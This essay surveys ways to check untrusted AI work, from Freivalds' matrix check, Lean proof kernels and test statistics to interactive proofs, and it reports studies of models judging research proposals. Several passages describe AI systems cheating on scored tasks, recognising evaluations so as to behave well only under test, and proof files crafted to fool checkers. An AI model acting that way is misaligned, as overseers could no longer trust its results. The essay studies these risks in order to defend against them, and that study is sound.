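Someone who claims that a program misbehaves on some input can hand over that input, and the overseer can check the claim by running the program on it in a sandbox. The claim that a program never misbehaves covers all inputs, and testing a few of them proves little if somebody has hidden a flaw on purpose. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular number out of 2⁶⁴. A million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding that number.

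The inspector who opened 44 of 1,000 boxes avoided this problem by testing a weaker claim, that fewer than 100 were empty. That claim is too weak for an overseer who needs to know that there are no flaws at all. A formal proof can cover every input, if somebody can write one. For certain calculations, there is also a way to make even a single error show up in a random test.

### Freivalds' check

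In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test for multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with as many rows as columns. Each entry in the product of two matrices *A* and *B* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. The top left entry, for example, is the first number in *A*'s first row times the first number in *B*'s first column, plus the second times the second, and so on. For two matrices with 1,000 rows each, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

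Suppose an untrusted system returns a table *C* and claims that it equals *AB*. The overseer makes a list *r* of random zeros and ones, one for each column, and then:

1. multiplies *B* by *r*, which gives a list of numbers;
2. multiplies *A* by that list, which gives *A(Br)*;
3. multiplies *C* by *r*, and rejects *C* if *Cr* differs from *A(Br)*.

The overseer never calculates *AB*. Each step multiplies a table by a single list, which takes at most a million multiplications for tables of this size.

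Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the system returns [[19, 22], [43, 51]], which has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists *r*:

| *r* | *A(Br)* | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejected |
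| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejected |

Half of the lists expose this error, and at least half expose any wrong answer of any size. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*, and suppose that its entry in row *i* and column *j* is a nonzero number *d*. Row *i* of *Dr* is then *d* times the *j*-th number in *r*, plus a contribution from the rest of *r*. If the *j*-th number switches from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed, row *i* of *Dr* changes by *d*, so it cannot be zero both times. At least one list in each such pair therefore exposes the error.

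A true product always passes, so the check is complete. A false one passes a single round with a probability of at most one half, and 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. For tables of 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. (For the two-row example, the check is more work than multiplying.)

An overseer could instead recalculate 20 entries chosen at random. If one entry in a million were wrong, this would have only a 20-in-a-million chance of finding it. Freivalds' check does far better because each round combines many entries, so a single wrong number can change the check's result wherever it is.

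As with the inspector's boxes, the system must not be able to foresee the random choice, so the overseer has to choose *r* after receiving *C*. A system that knew *r* would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of *C* and still pass the check. The overseer still has to forecast whether the random numbers will stay secret until the system has committed to an answer.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

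Freivalds' check rejects a wrong matrix product but doesn't supply the right one. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get right answers out of a program that is sometimes wrong, a method called self-correction. It works for functions with a suitable structure.

The simplest are linear functions, for which *f(x + y)* = *f(x)* + *f(y)*. Suppose a program *P* is supposed to calculate one but gives wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs, and the overseer doesn't know which. To find *f(x)*, the overseer picks a random number *r*, runs the program on *x + r* and on *r*, and calculates

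*P(x + r)* − *P(r)*

If both answers are right, this equals *f(x)*, because the contribution of *r* cancels out.

For example, let *f(x)* be 7*x*, with numbers wrapping round to 0 after 100. The right answer for *x* = 5 is 35. Suppose *P* returns 36 for that input and is right everywhere else. The overseer picks *r* = 40. The program returns 12 for 45 and 78 for 40, and 12 − 78 = −66, which wraps round to 35, the right answer for 5. Of the 101 possible values of *r*, only 0 and 5 would have failed, because they make the overseer run the program on 5.

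*r* is equally likely to be any number, and so is *x + r*. If *P* is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two runs has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. This holds for every *x*, even one that an enemy chose. The overseer can repeat the calculation 11 times with fresh random numbers and take the most common result. The chance that six or more results are wrong is about three in a hundred million.

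If *P* is wrong on half of its inputs, the method fails, so the overseer has to know that errors are rare. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a way to test this without knowing any right answers. The overseer picks random pairs *x* and *y* and checks whether *P(x)* + *P(y)* = *P(x + y)*. If a fraction *δ* < 2/9 of all pairs fail, then *P* agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2*δ* of its inputs. If 1% or more of all pairs fail, the chance that 500 random pairs all pass is below 1%.

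The test doesn't show that *P* calculates the *right* linear function, since a program that always returned 8*x* would pass too. In the example, the overseer rules this out by using self-correction to calculate *f(1)* and checking that it is 7, because a linear function's value at 1 determines its values everywhere else.

All of this assumes that the program's answer depends only on the current input. A program that stored a record of its run on *r* could identify *x + r* as the second half of a pair and return an answer that makes the difference wrong. The overseer can prevent this by restarting the program between runs, but only if a restart clears its memory. The error rate also has to stay as low as it was during the test, which it will for a fixed program but may not for a system that keeps learning.

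Similar methods exist for polynomials and matrix products. They all turn one question into random questions of the same kind, then combine the answers to get the answer to the original. No one knows how to do that with a question such as whether a bridge design is safe.

### How many real tasks are like this?

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, and Paul Christiano, who formerly led language model alignment at OpenAI, disagree about how closely these mathematical cases resemble ordinary work. This matters because many people hope to hand AI safety research over to AI systems and check the results.

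Wentworth thinks it is circular to cite P and NP as evidence that checking is generally easier than solving. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP implies only that checking can be easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops, which is Turing's halting problem.

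Christiano replies that this example depends on borderline cases, and that a pile of sand would show the same thing. Anyone can make a pile more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall". But a customer who receives that pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asked for a program that stops, and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can reject it.

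An overseer can also ask for a proof along with the answer. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors. An overseer who receives only the product may have great trouble confirming this, but can do it almost at once if given the primes too. If a proof is too long to check, the overseer can reject it and ask for a shorter one. Many websites similarly have visitors format text with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML and the symbols are easier to check.

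Wentworth objects that telling a system to "try again" works only on answers that *look* borderline. An adversary would search for an answer that looks clearly fine but isn't. He grants that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, but says this is only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried a death sentence, he argues, hardly anyone would think themselves competent to review.

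Christiano answers that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. This is a good answer when the overseer can survive the fraud that gets through and the risk of being caught deters the rest. An accountant who finds one false invoice in ten will eventually catch a dishonest supplier, but the same detection rate would be useless against a system that needs to succeed only once.

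Christiano agreed that hidden security flaws are hard to find, because an attacker can put all their effort into one spot while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that once someone finds a flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, and that overseers will have AI systems to do the searching. He asked for an example of software with a flaw that remains hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. One reader replied that confirming flaws isn't enough, because after people fix the one the AI reported, they still don't know whether there is another.

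Wentworth thinks the lack of examples proves little. If there were flaws that people could not recognise even when told about them, people would usually not know that they had seen one. He takes the unreliability of juries as a hint that ordinary people often cannot tell which of two lawyers is right. (Another reader doubted this, since juries can go wrong for other reasons.)

Christiano suggests that if some flaws are impossible to confirm, there should be others that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred to confirm, and that we should look for those. In software, someone who claims to have found a way in can also demonstrate it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow the argument. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for C programs that look harmless but secretly misbehave, and found the tricks fairly easy for a layperson to recognise once they were explained.

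This side of the exchange seems stronger to me, because a demonstration settles whether a flaw is real. It is weaker evidence about large systems, since the contest programs were short and written by people. It also doesn't cover work whose flaws nobody can demonstrate at the time.

Wentworth returned to that kind of work in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he traces most of their differences about AI to this one disagreement. He expects that if he spent long enough researching almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. He expects that safety research by AI systems would often have similar unnoticed problems.

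One commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, and usually discovered clever features they would never have thought of. They also pointed out that a buyer needs a good enough refrigerator for a reasonable amount of effort, which is a much lower standard than finding the best one possible.

In the discussion below his essay, Wentworth argues that most real problems are outside NP. He could not write down a test for which refrigerator best fits his own long-term values. Even if an AI gave him a formal proof, he could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were right. In his second example, a hundred workers build a product that works only if every part does. If it fails on launch, the worker who made one connector may never learn whether that connector was at fault.

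Another commenter replied that the refrigerator isn't a hard problem in the technical sense, because nobody has stated it as a computational problem. This is correct, and it describes the difficulty better than "outside NP" does. The refrigerator has no specification like the timetable's rule that no student sits two exams at once. The connector example may have a specification, but the overseer lacks the information to apply it.

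### Judging research proposals

One way to measure this in current AI models is to compare how well they do a kind of work with how well they judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no certificate and no agreed score.

One study started from 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

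Researchers working alone agreed with one another about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal appeared. They estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

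The models did worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Because there were so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's lead is also uncertain.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit for answering the original question closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but got most of the other 18 wrong. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

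Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, but it was among the models that did no better than chance at telling which proposal in a pair was better. A researcher had scored one proposal in each pair at least 3 out of 5 and the other at least two points lower. For this task, the model found it easier to produce a decent answer than to recognise one.

The comparison between models and people in *TASTE* is not clear-cut. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their labels, while the models had not. A member of the team agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that a researcher had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The labels also reflect preferences, since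 nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project was more useful. A model that spotted a mistake shared by all the researchers would therefore lose marks for it.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

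*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether models can recognise a workable idea before anyone spends money on it. It pairs 1,099 machine learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference, with the scores reviewers gave the papers' methods. Those scores are independent of the test's designers, but they are still the reviewers' opinions.

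Models do much better at research when experiments provide a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems from AI research. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could reach the best human expert's score on each problem with an estimated 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

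The difference between the *TasteVal* and *TASTE* results suggests that a model's skill at scored research is a poor guide to its judgement where there is no score. The difference doesn't measure the gap between producing and judging, because the two use different tasks. An overseer can check a score by rerunning the experiment, but has to trust somebody's judgement of a proposal.

### Forecasts hidden in a judgement

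The judge's 77% agreement with experts was measured on proposals that nobody had designed to fool it. A system that learned to exploit the judge's preference for answers that stay close to the question could get bad proposals accepted much more often. Anyone who relies on such a judge therefore has to forecast how its errors will change once the overseen system has an incentive to exploit them.

Judging the proposals can also require a forecast. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give "number-go-up" tasks, whose numerical results are easy to verify, even to AI systems they don't trust. One example is making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and it is much harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

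The researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* ran into the same difficulty. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the scorers' discussions to find out why they had disagreed. The most common cause, in 23% of cases, was that the scorers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

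## Checking results by tests and formal proofs

A mathematical theorem, unlike a research proposal, can come with a proof that a computer checks line by line. In late 2026, AI systems settled several old mathematical problems with proofs of this kind. People could accept the results without having foreseen the arguments, even in one case where mathematicians had argued for the opposite answer.

That case is the invariant subspace problem. A rotation about a vertical axis moves most lines, but it maps the axis onto itself, and also the horizontal plane through the origin. Mathematicians call these invariant subspaces of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a type of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample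 that an internal version of Claude had found.

In 2023 the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a preprint claiming that such a subspace always exists. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) points out that the new theorem contradicts both. Because Claude's proof had passed a mechanical check, nobody had to find the mistakes in the preprints to know that they were wrong.

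### How Lean checks a proof

Claude wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. People who use Lean seldom write out every step. Instead, they call *tactics*, programs that search for the steps. It is safe for tactics to be complicated and full of bugs, because a separate program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Suppose one step uses the theorem "every prime greater than 2 is odd" to conclude that 7 is odd. The kernel checks that the proof also shows that 7 is prime and greater than 2, and rejects the step if either part is missing.

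A fault in the kernel could let a false proof through, so programmers have independently written several kernels that can check the same proof. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented one written in Lean itself and proved parts of it correct. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel and can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Go Check Yourself rebuilt Claude's proof from its source files and ran it through three kernels, including Carneiro's, which all accepted it.

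A dishonest author could also try to get around the kernel. Lean files can run any code while a computer builds them, so a malicious file could tamper with the computer, or change the notation so that a trivial statement looks like a famous one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator:

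1. The overseer writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement to prove and a blank where the proof should go.
2. The untrusted system submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they depend on. It also checks that the kernels accept the proof, and that the proof takes nothing for granted except the axioms the overseer allowed.

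The overseer still has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator works, that the kernels don't all share a bug, and that the sandbox is secure. Only the last assumption depends on how capable the system is. The manual adds the assumption that nobody made a mistake in the challenge file.

### What people still have to read

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they meant. For example, the invariant subspace problem is about *closed* subspaces, meaning those that contain every point their own points converge to. Without the word "closed", the problem is easy, because every operator has an invariant subspace. One can be built by applying the operator repeatedly to any point except the origin and collecting all the finite combinations of the results. The operator maps this collection into itself, and the collection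 is always too small to fill the space. As a test, Go Check Yourself deleted the condition from the formal statement, and Lean correctly rejected Claude's proof.

The definitions behind a formal statement also need checking. In the 1980s Enflo and Charles Read found operators without closed invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, which have lengths but may lack angles. If the Lean file had defined its space as a general Banach space, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a result known for forty years. Go Check Yourself traced each name in the statement back to its definition and confirmed that the space was a Hilbert space.

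The last thing to read is the list of axioms, the statements a proof uses without proving them. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, and Lean's documentation warns that a false one makes it possible to prove anything. For example, the kernel would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from someone who had added "1 = 2" as an axiom. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Claude's proof depends on 55,855 definitions and earlier results, and Go Check Yourself found only Lean's three standard axioms among them.

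The amount that people have to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. A person reading one line a second without a break would need 150 days to read the result. The theorem itself fits in a sentence: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation of a set of OpenAI results into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

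### An exotic sphere

Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without knowing whether the published argument for it works. Two days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI put out six papers and a Lean proof in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere can be matched with the ordinary sphere smoothly in both directions. Smoothness is stricter than continuity. For example, the function *y* = *x*³ matches the real numbers with themselves continuously in both directions, but its inverse has a vertical slope at zero and so isn't smooth there. An *exotic* sphere can be matched with the ordinary one continuously in both directions, but not smoothly in both.

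The Lean theorem states that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the papers claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. Its argument also differs from the lead paper's, which uses a tool called Khovanov homology.

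Kim Morrison helped develop the approach that the lead paper follows. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that this approach has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison was joking, but has started a project to write the proof and invites others to set their AI systems to work on it.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) reads the formal statement condition by condition. The statement omits a condition that textbooks often include, that the space is compact, which roughly means that it doesn't extend to infinity. A topologist can show that compactness follows from the other conditions. If it didn't, someone might have refuted the formal statement with a non-compact space, and the kernel would have accepted the proof even though the real question was still open.

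The audit also lists the definitions inside the proof as still to be inspected. These matter less, because the conclusion doesn't mention them and the kernel checks every step from them to the conclusion.

### What 300 passed tests show

Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of these problems long before any AI system solved them. Most software has no exact written specification, and a useless program can satisfy a partial one. If a specification for sorting a list required the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. Most developers therefore run the program on examples and look at the results.

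An overseer can use a run of passed tests to put a bound on how often a system fails. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and the chance is smaller if it fails more often. So an overseer who sees 300 passes and no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* passes without a failure give a bound of roughly 3/*n*.

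This is a weak guarantee for a heavily used system. At a failure rate of 1%, a system that answers a million requests a day fails on 10,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the overseer would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in later cases as it did in the tests. This assumption can fail if the system can recognise that a case is not a test. Suppose it can do so for 10% of real cases, for example because they involve real money. The tests bound its failure rate at 1% on the other 90%, but provide no bound for the 10% it recognises. At worst, it fails on all of those, and the overall bound rises from 1% to about 11%.

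An overseer can avoid this problem by testing real work. If the system hands over 10,000 finished translations, the overseer can check 300 at random before sending any out. This works only if the overseer can judge a translation before anyone uses it.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how well tests predict human reviewers' judgement of the work. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Human developers had already completed each task and written tests for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

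METR's staff read 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could have used as it stood. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, whereas the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on a whole task. The estimates are rough because METR's staff hadn't worked on the projects.

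In a larger study, METR (2026) asked software projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real software problems and scores solutions by running tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 by human developers, and METR didn't tell them which were which. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years before.

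The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR scored models relative to that rate. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or didn't fix the problem.

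METR doesn't take this as evidence that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models write better code but still fall short of what maintainers want on some problems. FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, scores code by criteria maintainers wrote. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of problems (Hyrax, 2026).

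Tests can also reject good work, which is a failure of completeness. OpenAI found that tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every change that would solve the problem. This seems to have mattered little in METR's study, where maintainers looked at AI changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

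Maintainers are not a perfect standard either, since they approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had accepted. An overseer who replaces tests with human review gets a check that covers more of what people care about but is less consistent.

### Scoring safety research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour that tests can score, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. For each, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small language model out of the behaviour. In each attempt, the agents trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

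Chen and colleagues designed the scoring so that a high score would be hard to get without a real change in behaviour. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of its gap to 100%. They combined the benchmarks by multiplying these fractions and taking a root (the geometric mean). A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 1/3. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

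Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then picked one method for each behaviour and tested the trained models in simulated conversations designed to provoke that behaviour. The models did better than before in almost every comparison, as did larger models trained with the same methods. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

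Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score in the simulated conversations to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

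Systems sometimes pass a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 attempts for cheating, and they warn that cheating might be harder to catch in an agent that pursues a high score more persistently. In the experiments with larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise an evaluation. Without that rule, the agents could have produced a model that behaves well only in tests.

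These results support handing safety work over to models when that work has good benchmarks. They show little about work that has no score, and *TASTE* found that models are poor at judging proposals for such work. Chen and colleagues also checked for lost abilities in only three areas, so a method might have damaged another ability, such as giving medical advice, without anyone noticing.

### Effects that come late or go unmeasured

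A test can miss serious harm if it leaves out the effect that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which also measured deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Testing heartbeats in more patients would not have revealed this.

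Once somebody has thought of an unmeasured effect, an overseer can measure it. Late effects are harder to check, because the evidence may arrive only after the overseer must decide. Engineers can drive heavy lorries over a new bridge before it opens, but they can't wait forty years to see whether the steel rusts. They can instead test samples in salt spray for a few weeks, if they have reason to think the results predict how the steel will rust over forty years of weather.

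If a step is reversible, the overseer can try it on a small scale, watch the results, and undo it if they are bad. For example, a company can give a new program to 1% of its customers and withdraw it if complaints rise. No one can reliably undo sending an email or publishing a recipe for a poison, so before a step like that, someone needs a model of how the world will respond, as well as a passed test.

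AI safety research has both kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce. If developers get quick feedback on a model's abilities and slow feedback on its safety, they will tend to improve its abilities faster than its safety.

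*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes how automated safety research could go wrong without any sabotage. In this scenario, AI systems do the research meant to make their successor safe and also assess whether it has worked. The results look convincing but contain a systematic error that neither people nor the AI systems notice, so the developers train the successor, wrongly confident that it is safe. If the research had simply found no solution, the developers would have known and could have held off.

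### What testers still have to forecast

When a proof is machine-checked, the main thing left to predict is whether the checking went wrong, either because every proof-checking kernel shares a fault or because someone misread the statement being proved. A cleverer proof doesn't make either error more likely, but a prover that searches for such faults could find one that honest users never encounter.

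Someone who relies on tests has to predict whether the system can tell the tests from real work, whether later work will resemble them, and which effects are worth measuring. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI models to help with some of this prediction. One model would learn from the failures of earlier generations of AI systems to predict what might go wrong in the next, so researchers could build tests for it in advance. Another would predict whether a training method will work, so researchers could save long experiments for the most promising ideas.

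Vinge's principle doesn't rule out either model, because the models would predict types of failure and the results of training, not what a system will do at a particular moment. But a model that has learned from earlier generations can easily miss a failure that none of them had.

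## Interactive proofs with an untrusted prover

A kernel must check every line of a Lean proof before accepting it. For some claims, an overseer can avoid reading the full argument by questioning the system that makes the claim. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. The *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for the claim, and the *verifier* is the weaker party that questions the prover and decides whether to accept the claim.

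Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the socks, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She has to say whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

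The man can check the claim without seeing the colours, because he knows the answer to each question and his friend can answer reliably only if she has told the truth.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, the same year László Babai introduced a similar model. In later protocols, a verifier asks random questions to check calculations that it could never carry out itself.

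### The sum-check protocol

In the sum-check protocol, from around 1990, a prover convinces a verifier that it has correctly added up a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. Take

*g(x, y, z)* = 2*x*³ + *xz* + *yz*

There are eight inputs made of zeros and ones. The first term adds 2 for each of the four inputs where *x* is 1. The other two terms each add 1 for two of the inputs, so the sum is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12.

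As in the self-correction example, numbers wrap round to 0 after 100, and the verifier picks its random numbers from 0 to 100. An honest run goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It leaves *x* open, adds up *g* over the four combinations of *y* and *z*, and sends the result, 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *X*, say 2. The polynomial's value there is 69, so the prover must now show that *g*(2, *y*, *z*) adds up to 69 over the four combinations of *y* and *z*. It sends 34 + *Y*, and the verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69.
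3. The verifier picks 4 for *Y*, which gives 38. The prover sends 16 + 6*Z*, and the verifier checks that 16 + 22 = 38.
4. The verifier picks 3 for *Z*, which gives 34. It then calculates *g*(2, 4, 3) itself, gets 16 + 6 + 12 = 34, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The true first polynomial would fail the verifier's check, because its values at 0 and 1 add to 12. The prover therefore has to send a different one, and the same problem recurs in every round:

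| Variable left open | Prover's message | True polynomial | Random number | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8*X*³ + 3*X* + 1 | 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
| *y* | 34 + 3*Y* | 34 + *Y* | 4 | 46 | 38 |
| *z* | 16 + 14*Z* | 16 + 6*Z* | 3 | 58 | 34 |

Each message passes its check, because the values at 0 and 1 add to 13 in the first round, 71 in the second and 46 in the third. But the last message commits the prover to *g*(2, 4, 3) = 58, and the verifier rejects because it calculates 34.

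The prover would have gone undetected if the verifier had picked 0 for *X*, because the false polynomial and the true one both equal 1 there, and the prover would have had only true claims left to defend. But two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one. Over the three rounds, the verifier therefore has at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 unlucky choices, each with a 1 in 101 chance, so it accepts a false claim less than 5% of the time. In general, with *n* variables, a degree of at most *d* in each, and arithmetic that wraps round at a prime *p*, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most *nd*/*p*. If *p* is 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound in this example falls to about two in a billion billion.

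The verifier saves much more work when the polynomial has more variables. With 50 variables, there are about a million billion inputs made of zeros and ones, but the verifier only checks 50 short messages and evaluates the polynomial once, at a point the prover could not predict.

### From sums to whole computations

Many logical questions can be written in this form. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. These rules turn a logical formula into a polynomial that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the inputs that make the formula true.

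Suppose the formula describes the inputs on which a program misbehaves. If the prover shows the sum is zero, the program never misbehaves. (The prime has to be larger than the number of inputs, so that the count can't wrap round to zero.) Random tests could not rule out misbehavior on one input in 2⁶⁴. But unless the prover finds a shortcut, it has to add up 2⁶⁴ terms.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can do even more, a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover with unlimited computing power can prove to a verifier with limited time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Both limits are a fixed power of the input's length. For many board games, on boards of any size, PSPACE includes the question of whether the first player can force a win within a set number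 of moves. A verifier who plays badly could therefore check a perfect player's claim to have a winning strategy without understanding the strategy.

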